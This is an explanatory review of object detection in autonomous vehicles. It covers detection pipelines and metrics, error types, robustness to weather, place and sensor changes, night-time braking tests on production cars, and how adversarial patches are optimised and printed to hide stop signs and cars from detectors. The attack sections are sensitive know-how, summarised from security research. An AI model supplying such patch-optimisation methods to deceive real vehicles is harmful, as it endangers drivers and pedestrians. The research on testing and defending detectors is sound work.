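# Object detectors in autonomous driving: robustness to attack and changed conditions, active learning, and safety arguments

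## How does a vehicle detect other road users, and what counts as a failure?

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in an image or other sensor reading and identifying each one. In a road vehicle, a learned model called an object detector does this many times a second. It marks each car, cyclist, pedestrian or traffic sign with a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and other software uses the boxes to control braking and steering. The model learns from example images in which people have drawn the boxes by hand. It may fail when a road scene is unlike those examples or when somebody deliberately tries to deceive it.

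Detectors are used in two kinds of vehicle, which differ in who has to notice a mistake. The industry's standard classification, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The driver stays in charge up to Level 2. *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, describes Level 0 as warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking, and Level 2 as a car that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the complete driving task, though a Level 3 system may require a human to take over and a Level 4 system drives itself only under limited conditions. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes from Level 2 upwards, so its records include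 both kinds of vehicle. If a detector misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver in a Level 2 car may still brake, but a driverless Level 4 car has no one to do so.

A detector's input depends on its sensor. A camera records ambient light as pixels, so a single image is detailed but doesn't directly measure distance. LiDAR scans the surroundings with laser light and records the reflections as points in three dimensions. Radar emits radio waves and derives distance from the frequency shift of the echo. Sivaraman and Trivedi (2013), in *Looking at Vehicles on the Road*, described radar as fairly consistent in all weathers but noisy and narrow in view, LiDAR as cleaner and wider but more sensitive to rain and snow, and cameras as cheap and informative but sensitive to light and weather. Their view that only cameras could truly recognise a vehicle is now out of date, because learned detectors draw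 three-dimensional boxes directly from LiDAR points. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built eight such detectors into a simulated car, and their settings illustrate what happens after detection.

### From one frame to the brakes

Given a single frame from a forward-facing camera, older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify and refine each region. One-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes at positions across the image. Both approaches produce many overlapping candidate boxes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the original YOLO design scores each box by multiplying three factors: the probability that an object is there, the probability of the class given an object, and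 the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The true box is unknown on the road, so the network has to estimate the overlap too.

The software then discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, which Schreier and colleagues set at 0.3. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also discards some real road users that are faint, distant or half-hidden.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes coincide. It is the area that the boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. For boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of only 0.33. A given shift therefore lowers the IoU more for objects that appear small in the image,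 such as distant pedestrians.

Many of the surviving boxes are duplicates, such as several on the same car, and non-maximum suppression removes them. It sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the next highest box left. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives 0.7 as a typical limit for region proposals; Schreier and colleagues used 0.2 for their LiDAR boxes. In the worked example, both boxes survive a limit of 0.7, but a limit of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring one. If the two boxes belonged to two people walking side by side, the software would then have deleted a pedestrian the model had detected. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) lists this among the known weaknesses of detectors in dense scenes.

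Some recent detectors do without the deletion rule. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, the developer's own account of its model, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train one output branch that assigns many boxes to each object and a second that assigns just one. The model can use the second branch alone at run time, which makes the rule unnecessary. This does not make a half-hidden person easier to find, as *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* acknowledges.

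Tracking links the boxes of successive frames into one object with a path and a speed. Schreier and colleagues estimated speed by dividing the distance between the last two box centres by the time between them, and passed an object to the planner only after it had appeared in four consecutive frames. This prevents a false detection in a single frame from triggering the brakes, but it also delays the response to a child who steps out from behind a van. Tracking can also follow a vehicle through frames in which the detector misses it. In *Learning, Modeling, and Understanding Vehicle Surround Using Multi-Modal Sensing* (Sivaraman, 2013), the detector found 80.2% of vehicles frame by frame on a cloudy urban drive with a dirty windscreen, and 91.7% with a tracker added.

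The planner in such a modular system receives the list of tracked objects but not the image, so it cannot take into account an object that has been dropped from the list. It chooses a series of waypoints, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking.

### Recall, precision and mean average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct. False positives per frame is the number of wrong detections divided by the number of frames.

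Recall, the share of detections that are false, and the number of false positives per frame are best considered together. Sivaraman's first, conventionally trained detector had a recall of 89.5% on a sunny highway, but 51.1% of its detections were false, or 4.2 per frame. On the cloudy urban drive, the false share rose to 79.7%, while false positives per frame barely changed, at 4.0. The urban road held fewer cars, so the detector made about one correct detection per frame instead of four, and a similar number of false positives made up a larger share of its output.

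Mean average precision (mAP) compresses this into one number. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, give the recipe. Collect the detections from every image, match each to at most one real object, and sort them by falling confidence. Then, for each confidence level *c*, compute

precision(*c*) = correct detections scoring at least *c* ÷ all detections scoring at least *c*

recall(*c*) = correct detections scoring at least *c* ÷ all real objects

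Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after smoothing so that precision never rises as recall grows. For example, suppose a scene has two cars and the detector makes three detections, which are right, wrong and right in descending order of confidence. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 1/2 and 2/3 from there to full recall, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over all classes. Benchmarks modelled on the COCO image collection also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Other benchmarks use different rules, and *USC* (2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation, so mAP values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

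None of these formulas accounts for danger. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk Ranked Recall* that a detector that finds two of four vehicles has a recall of 0.5, whichever two it finds. For 24 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, they calculated which labelled objects could hit the car before it could stop if everyone accelerated in the worst possible way. Only 952 of the 27,973 objects could. A detector that missed all 952 and found everything else would still have a recall of 96.6%.

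That is an extreme case. Real detectors do not usually fail that way, because near objects are large and therefore easier to find, and Bansal and colleagues themselves saw recall for the risky objects follow the same trend as ordinary recall. Schreier and colleagues offer the best evidence for mAP. They tested 16 detectors, each of the eight designs at two stages of training, on 36 simulated routes in dense traffic. Average precision correlated with the number of collisions at 0.90 and with the overall driving score at 0.81. Weighting objects by closeness raised the correlation with collisions to 0.96. All 16 detectors used the same planner, and half were only halfway through training, which probably widened the spread in quality and inflated the correlations. Still, mAP looks like a fair guide to which of two detectors will lead to better driving on average, though it cannot assure that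 a detector will find a particular pedestrian.

### What each error does to the driving

Detection errors come in four basic kinds, which Bolya and colleagues separate by IoU. A missed object has no detection. An invented object is a box whose IoU with any real object is at most 0.1. A misclassified object has a well-placed box, with an IoU of at least 0.5, but the wrong class. A misplaced object has the right class but a poorly placed box, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Their scheme also includes duplicates and boxes wrong in both class and place. These categories describe the detector's output and may not identify the cause of an error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most errors the scheme counts as misplacement come from the part of the detector that assigns classes.

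Misses are the most dangerous. In the simulations of *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), one missed vehicle and one missed pedestrian each led to a collision. More often the detector finds the object late, and then the cost is hard braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, put numbers on this. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

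*a* = Δ*v*² ÷ 2(*R* − Δ*v* · *t*)

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time of the system, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car closing on a stopped lorry at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 2 m/s² if the lorry enters the object list at 60 metres, which is roughly the limit of comfortable braking. At 20 metres it needs 7.3 m/s², an emergency stop.

Detecting objects that aren't there makes a car brake unnecessarily. In the 2021 simulations, a false box with one corner in the car's lane was enough to stop the car. Kaul and colleagues describe a system that tracked a phantom object for 19 seconds on a recorded drive. Braking gently in response would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total. Bansal and colleagues regard a car with phantom obstacles as hard to drive but still safe, which seems generous if another car is following closely. *Evaluating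 Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) holds that, for safety, a detector should find the dangerous objects even if that means some false alarms.

Giving an object the wrong class matters less for avoiding a collision than for predicting movement or reading traffic signs. A car should not drive into anything, whatever its class, but a cyclist is likely to move and a parked motorcycle is not, and a sign's meaning depends entirely on its class. Misplacing another car can put it in the wrong lane or at the wrong distance, so that the vehicle brakes late or for no reason. The scoring rule can exaggerate position errors. Under the two-metre matching rule that Kaul and colleagues used, a box 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, although a planner might cope with it well.

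Most errors require little response from the car. Across three detection systems and two datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The remaining share still overstates the number of critical errors, because their collision test ignores lanes. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical were outside the vehicle's path.

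### Model-level and system-level failure

A model-level failure is a wrong output from the detector, while a system-level failure is a wrong action or display by the whole vehicle. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) measures system-level failures in simulation by counting how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard when it didn't need to. Its collision count excludes side and rear impacts, as well as collisions where the need to brake arose too late for braking to help.

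An attack can often fool the detector without causing the car to break a traffic rule. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from detectors. At model level, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average. The researchers then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated driving system, and the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds. The patterns worked poorly at close range, so the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. The same group went on to design patterns that took tracking and braking distance into account, and those did cause violations.

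### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Failures at either level can arise without anyone's intent. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, such as snow after training in sunshine, a new city or a different camera. Sivaraman's improved detector, retrained on its own mistakes, may illustrate the effect. Its recall fell from 93.5% on the sunny highway to 80.2% on the cloudy urban drive, and its share of false detections rose from 7.1% to 41.7%. Road type, light and a smeared windscreen all changed at once, so it is unclear which of them made the results worse.

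An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, scene or signal, made so that the model fails. Engineers can estimate how often a detector fails in different weather and places by sampling those conditions. But an attacker searches for a rare input that makes the detector fail, and a low average failure rate is weak evidence that no such input exists.

How well the search goes depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which changes to a pattern lower the detector's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the internals, and must either try patterns and observe the results or optimise a pattern on another model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call the second method a transfer attack, and the pattern may work much less well on the target. One of the five stop-sign attacks targeted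 Faster R-CNN. When Wang and colleagues tested the original researchers' sign images on a separately trained Faster R-CNN, the overall success rate was 5.2%, and all the successes were at distances between 40 and 45 metres.

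## How much accuracy do detectors lose when weather, place or equipment changes?

Sivaraman's two drives differed in too many ways to show which change had hurt the detector. To isolate one cause, researchers take a labelled test set, add artificial fog, snow, blur or sensor noise, and run the same detector on the clean and altered versions. The scenes are otherwise identical, so any drop in accuracy comes from the alteration. Researchers call a set of these altered copies a corruption benchmark.

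Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, made an early one for camera detectors. They borrowed 15 corruptions from work on image classification, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), and applied each at five strengths, which gives 75 altered copies of the test set. Developers must not train on any of the 15, because the aim is to measure how a detector copes with faults it has never met. Two numbers summarise the result:

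mean corrupted accuracy = sum of the accuracies on all altered copies ÷ number of copies

retained share = mean corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

Their separate test on simulated fog gives a small example of the calculation. Faster R-CNN, trained on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, had an mAP of 36.4 on clean images, 30.2 in light fog, 25.1 in medium fog and 18.7 in thick fog, where about 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. The three fog scores average 24.7, so the detector retained 24.7 ÷ 36.4, or 68%, of its accuracy. Over the full set of 75 copies, the same detector averaged 12.2 and retained about a third of its accuracy.

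The retained share can rise even when corruption lowers the score by as many points as before. Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger image-processing network and tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4, so the retained share rose from 50% to 57%, although corruption still lowered the score by about 18 points. The share also depends on which corruptions are averaged. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves edges and outlines in place, while impulse noise alters a few pixels and does far more harm. The benchmark weights both equally, although cars encounter fog more often than impulse noise, so a retained share of 33% does not predict accuracy on the road.

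### Camera, LiDAR and fused detectors

The 2019 corruptions apply only to images. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around objects using cameras, LiDAR or both. These include weather, sensor noise, fast-moving objects, distorted object shapes, and misaligned cameras and LiDAR. They tested 24 detectors on corrupted versions of three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. The table gives mAP on nuScenes for the best detector of each type.

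| Detector | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 | 20.2 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 51.6 |

Averaged over every corruption, the camera detector BEVFormer kept 55% of its clean accuracy, the LiDAR detector CenterPoint 84%, and BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, 89%. These averages are not directly comparable, because a detector that uses only one sensor is unaffected by faults in the other. The four kinds of weather affect all three detectors, and across them BEVFormer kept 63%, CenterPoint 89% and BEVFusion 90%. Adding cameras to LiDAR raised accuracy in every kind of weather but hardly changed the proportion lost.

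Detectors lost much more accuracy on KITTI. Simulated snow cut PV-RCNN, a LiDAR detector, from 84.4 to 52.4 on cars, and cut the fused detector Focals Conv from 85.9 to 34.8. Dong and colleagues think the nuScenes detectors held up because their training data already included rain, whereas KITTI's scenes are all from clear days. That seems likely, though the scoring may have helped too. KITTI counts a car as found only if the IoU of the three-dimensional boxes exceeds 0.7, while nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so a box of the wrong size can still match. Fusion also did worse than LiDAR alone on KITTI when snow degraded both sensors.

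Equipment faults lowered scores on nuScenes more than weather did. When part of the LiDAR's field of view was missing, CenterPoint fell to 20.8 and BEVFusion to 27.2. A LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep, so software shifts each point to correct for the car's movement during the sweep. Small random errors in that correction lowered CenterPoint to 11.0 and BEVFusion to 27.6. When one sensor's data lagged a step behind the other's, BEVFusion scored 49.0, lower than CenterPoint scored with LiDAR alone and no fault.

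Newer fused detectors have improved on this, mostly when the weather changes. In its developers' own test, the lighter version of *DepthFusion* (2025) averaged 63.1 mAP across the nuScenes corruptions, 6.7 points below its clean score. It kept 90% of that score, while BEVFusion kept 89%. DepthFusion lost less than 3 points under weather and distorted objects, while BEVFusion lost an average of 6.6 in weather. Most of DepthFusion's remaining loss must therefore come from faulty, moving or misaligned sensors.

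Two papers from 2026 use the same approach. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds snow, fog and motion blur to cameras and LiDAR together, at matching strength, which is closer to a real storm than corrupting one sensor at a time. Its model was trained only on clean data, and its developers report that it beat its rivals on every type of LiDAR corruption they tried. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), from September, still uses the 27 corruptions from 2023 and still includes BEVFormer and CenterPoint in its comparisons. Fused detectors therefore seem the most robust at present, but the recent evidence comes from developers comparing their own detectors with older ones, on faults that anyone can study in advance.

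### Simulated and real bad weather

Simulated snow is a useful test only if detectors that handle it also handle real snow. Michaelis and colleagues checked this on BDD100K, a set of American driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on real rain and snow, then trained it on daytime images and tested it on night ones.

Accuracy fell from 27.8 in clear weather to 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow (85% of the clear-weather score), and from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night (72% of the daytime score). The same design lost much more on corrupted Cityscapes, where its accuracy fell by two-thirds. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that the benchmark is, on average, harsher than ordinary bad weather. The small loss in rain doesn't show that rain is harmless, because many of the BDD100K images labelled "rainy" show a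 wet road and no falling rain.

The benchmark is better checked by its ranking of detectors, which only partly matched their ranking in real snow and at night. The same researchers trained three versions of Faster R-CNN: one on ordinary images, one on images repainted in the style of random paintings, and one on both. The repainting was meant to stop the detector from relying on surface texture. On corrupted Cityscapes, the mixed version scored 17.2, the painted version 14.7 and the ordinary version 12.2. In real snow, the mixed version again came first, with 24.2, but the ordinary version scored 23.6 and the painted version 18.7. The order at night was the same as in snow.

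So the benchmark ranking had the right version first but the other two in reverse order. The painted version had lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, and BDD100K's snow was probably too mild for its robustness to make up the difference. The benefit of mixed training was also much smaller in real conditions. It raised the score on corrupted images by 41%, but the score in real snow by less than 3% and the score at night by about 5%. These results cover only one detector design and one real dataset, and a harder test might have matched the benchmark more closely.

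For three-dimensional detectors, Dong and colleagues say that results on their simulated weather agree with results on real bad-weather data, but they accept that a gap remains because a car may meet a snowstorm and an unusual object at the same time. They name three datasets recorded in real bad weather: Seeing Through Fog, Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions, and Ithaca365. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes Ithaca365 as designed for robustness research, with scenes in rain and snow. The bad-weather datasets are small and come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the big training sets, so a detector's failure on them could be due to the snow or to the change of city. Ithaca365 reduces this problem by covering the same route repeatedly in different weather.

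If a developer had to choose, I would suggest using simulation to find faults and real recordings to estimate how much those faults matter.

### A new country and a new sensor

A change of place can reduce accuracy more than any weather in these tests. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five driving datasets into one format, trained a LiDAR detector called PointRCNN on each, and tested every version on all five. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, and another, Waymo, in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 85.3, and the one trained on KITTI had 11.9.

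The German-trained detector still found American cars but drew their boxes badly. In the reverse test, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there when the IoU needed for a match was lowered from 0.7 to 0.4 or below. The boxes were wrong mainly because cars differ in size between countries. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was a Volkswagen Golf of about 4 metres. LiDAR measures only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on.

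A small error of this kind is enough to fail the test. Suppose a predicted box is centred on a truck, but its length is 20% too small and its width and height are each 10% too small. The predicted box lies inside the true box, so its IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the truck counts as missed and the predicted box counts as a false alarm.

To measure how much of the drop came from car size, the researchers replaced each detected car's dimensions with the true ones, leaving its centre and direction unchanged. The score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, recovering nearly nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. Because only average dimensions are available on the road, they also resized the cars in the German training data to match the American average and trained the detector a little further, which brought the score to 53.3. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes brought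 it to 70.9, so it is worth considering which scenes to label.

The original drop is less dangerous than the figure of 11.9 suggests if planning mainly depends on whether an object is there. But a car that relies on a bounding box a metre too short may stop too close to a truck or cut in too early in front of it. Distant cars also remain a problem. At 50 to 70 metres, the KITTI detector scored only 12.0 even on KITTI itself, and zero on nuScenes.

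The sensors had changed along with the country. Waymo combines five LiDARs, while nuScenes uses one with 32 beams, and a car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many points on it. In a bird's-eye view evaluation, which ignores height, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes and 89.0 on Lyft data, which was recorded around Palo Alto with denser LiDAR. The researchers concluded that sensor quality matters more when the detector is in use than during training.

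### Production cars at night

Outsiders usually can't benchmark the detector in a production car, but they can test on a track whether the car brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, but IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that the effect is negligible on dark roads.

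Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested for IIHS whether better lighting or clothing would help cars brake for pedestrians at night. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints, where they make human movement easier for drivers to recognise. Street lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20.

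The Subaru hit the mannequin in 2% of its 53 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of 55, and the Mazda in 88% of 59. Reflective clothing often made things worse:

- The Honda did not slow at all for the jacket or the strips, under any street lighting. With the street lights on, it did slow for plain black or white clothing.
- The Mazda did not slow for the strips either. For the jacket it lost between 53% and 62% of its speed, depending on the lighting.
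- The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, and that one involved the strips.

Lighting helped in some cases. With low beams and no street lights, the Mazda slowed by 30% on average when the mannequin wore black. At 20 lux it slowed by 84%, which would reduce the impact speed to about 6 km/h instead of 28. White clothing helped the Mazda little at any light level.

Kidd and Spivey suspect that strips on black clothing break the body into pieces that the software no longer recognises as a person. Their test can't confirm this because it recorded what the cars did, not what the detectors reported. A car might detect a pedestrian and still fail to brake, for instance because the detector's confidence was below the threshold for emergency braking. The percentages are also a weak guide to other car models, since the test used three cars and at most three trials per condition. It does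 show that two cars on general sale failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing clothing meant to make them visible.

This test left out the fluorescent background that reflective strips usually have on real safety clothing. AAA, the American motoring association, tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The AASHTO Journal, published by US state transport officials, reports that the outfit's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. It also reports that, overall, the tested cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from zero in 2019.

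Flashing emergency lights may cause a similar problem, although the evidence is less direct. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The team, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, filmed a car fitted with emergency lights through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through four open research detectors. They did not test how any car behaved.

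On the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence in the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated and dropped below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. The SSD detector's confidence was 0.03 in one frame, compared with 0.98 in a frame without the lights. A threshold of 0.3, like the one Schreier and colleagues used, would have discarded that detection. In footage from another of the cameras, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured from the lamps. The three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried did not bridge these short gaps in detection. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark.

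This suggests that the lights may have contributed to the crashes, but doesn't show that they did. The team had no access to Tesla's detector, and the four they used were trained on general photographs, so a detector trained on driving footage may be more stable. Driver distraction was also a primary cause of the crashes. However, NHTSA, which investigated the crashes, told the team that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights.

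### Unfamiliar objects and uneven misses

All these tests use kinds of objects that the detector has trained on. A conventional detector can report only the classes on its list, and these lists are short. The nuScenes benchmark, for example, scores ten classes. If a mattress in the road is left unlabelled in the training images, training treats it as background and the detector learns to ignore it. The detector may still detect a mattress but classify it as a listed object, such as a car. mAP does not penalise a missed mattress, because recall counts only labelled objects. It counts a mattress classified as a car as a false alarm, even though braking for it may be the right response.

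Corruption benchmarks also don't test objects of unknown classes, and the closest they come is distorting familiar ones. When Dong and colleagues skewed the shapes of objects in KITTI, PV-RCNN's score fell from 84.4 to 47.7, a larger drop than in snow. A real object of an unknown class is unlikely to be easier to box than a skewed car, though the scoring is again strict about how well the box fits. Researchers have collected images of real road hazards to test this directly, but Dong and colleagues note that such collections are usually small because the hazards are rare.

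Averages can also hide a group of people whom the detector misses more often. Suppose a test set has 900 adults and 100 children, and a detector finds 95% of the adults and 75% of the children. Its overall recall for pedestrians is 93%, but it misses children five times as often as adults. One reason to expect such a gap is that children appear smaller in the image, and small objects are harder to detect. A 1.2-metre child 40 metres away appears the same height as a 1.8-metre adult 60 metres away. At night, dark skin or dark clothing could also make people harder to detect by lowering their contrast with the background.

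KITTI and nuScenes score pedestrians as a single class, so their headline results can't show differences between groups of pedestrians. Measuring those differences requires labels for age, skin tone or clothing, and enough people in each group at similar distances and in similar light. The IIHS trials compared only clothing, using one adult mannequin. All three cars performed worst or equal worst with the reflective strips, but the order of the other outfits varied by car. At 20 lux, the Mazda braked harder for the reflective jacket than for white clothing, while the Honda braked for white clothing but not for the jacket.

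## How are attacks on camera detectors built, and what do they achieve in research tests?

In the IIHS trials, two of the three cars failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, although nobody had designed the strips to cause this. An attacker uses a computer to search for a pattern that makes the detector fail, prints it, and fixes it to a sign, a person or a vehicle. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there.

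### The search for a pattern

The search takes place on a computer, with ordinary photographs. Software pastes a patch into each photograph, a step that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write as

altered image = photograph × (1 − *M*) + patch × *M*

*M* is a mask, a grid the size of the photograph with 1 wherever the patch covers the picture and 0 everywhere else. The software runs the detector on the altered image and records the detector's confidence score for the object. With white-box access, the software can then shift every pixel of the patch slightly in the direction that lowers that score, and it repeats this over many photographs. Developers train detectors in much the same way, except that they adjust the model rather than the patch.

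A pattern that works on a screen may contain colours that a printer can't produce, or detail too fine for a camera to record. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, who attacked the detection of stop signs, therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

average confidence over many views + *λ* × roughness + unprintability

Confidence here is the highest probability of "stop sign" in any candidate box. The target, YOLO v2, produces 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 boxes per image. It detects the sign if any box scores above the detection threshold, so the attack has to push even the highest score below it. Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *λ* sets how much it counts. Smoother patterns worked from further away. For each colour in the pattern, unprintability multiplies together the distances to all the colours the printer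 can produce, so the product is zero if the printer has that exact colour.

### Averaging over distances, angles and lighting

A pattern optimised on a single photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed when the sign appeared in a different part of the image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had proposed a general remedy called expectation over transformation. At each step, the software draws a random set of viewing conditions, such as distance, rotation, brightness and camera noise, and applies them to the patched object before running the model. It then changes the patch to improve the average result across these conditions.

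Suppose pattern A lowers a detector's confidence to 0.05 from one position but leaves it at 0.90 from two others, while pattern B gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.27. Pattern A has the best single result, but its average is 0.62 and B's is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.3, B hides the object at all three positions and A at only one. A car approaches a sign through a continuous range of positions, so B is more useful to an attacker.

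Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture. They printed a plastic turtle with an optimised surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. It labelled a patterned baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. Patterns that work under a wider range of conditions generally have to be larger and more visible changes. The method optimises only for the conditions that the attacker thought to include.

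### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known physical attack on road-sign recognition also targeted classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. They photographed it from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, and one of their classifiers labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. They then filmed it with a phone from a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 km/h. The classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

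In each of these images, however, the researchers had cropped the sign by hand before passing it to the classifier, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the full image. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, and both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never centred as neatly as a hand crop, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time, and the detector also uses the sign's surroundings. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

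Eykholt and colleagues responded to this in 2018. They optimised the attack against YOLO v2 itself, placing the sign at random positions and angles during the search. They tried a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, and filmed both, starting 9 metres away and stopping when the sign left the picture. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the search, so those results measure how well the attack transfers to another detector. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

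| Pattern | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

This showed that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector, at least at short range. The transfer figures are harder to interpret because a high detection threshold makes an object easier to hide, and Faster R-CNN kept only detections scoring at least 0.8 while YOLO v2 kept anything above 0.1. The rates also count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign. The 2017 study excluded such cases by counting only positions from which the classifier recognised the unaltered sign.

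Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, placing several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard. From within about 3 metres, YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called this result preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

### Patches and painted textures on vehicles

The same search can be used to hide cars from detectors. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) included a car among the objects it hid from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a later attack in which a printed patch on a car's bonnet kept YOLOv3 from detecting the car. But a flat patch is visible only from some directions, and the rest of the car still looks like a car, so researchers have optimised textures that cover the whole body.

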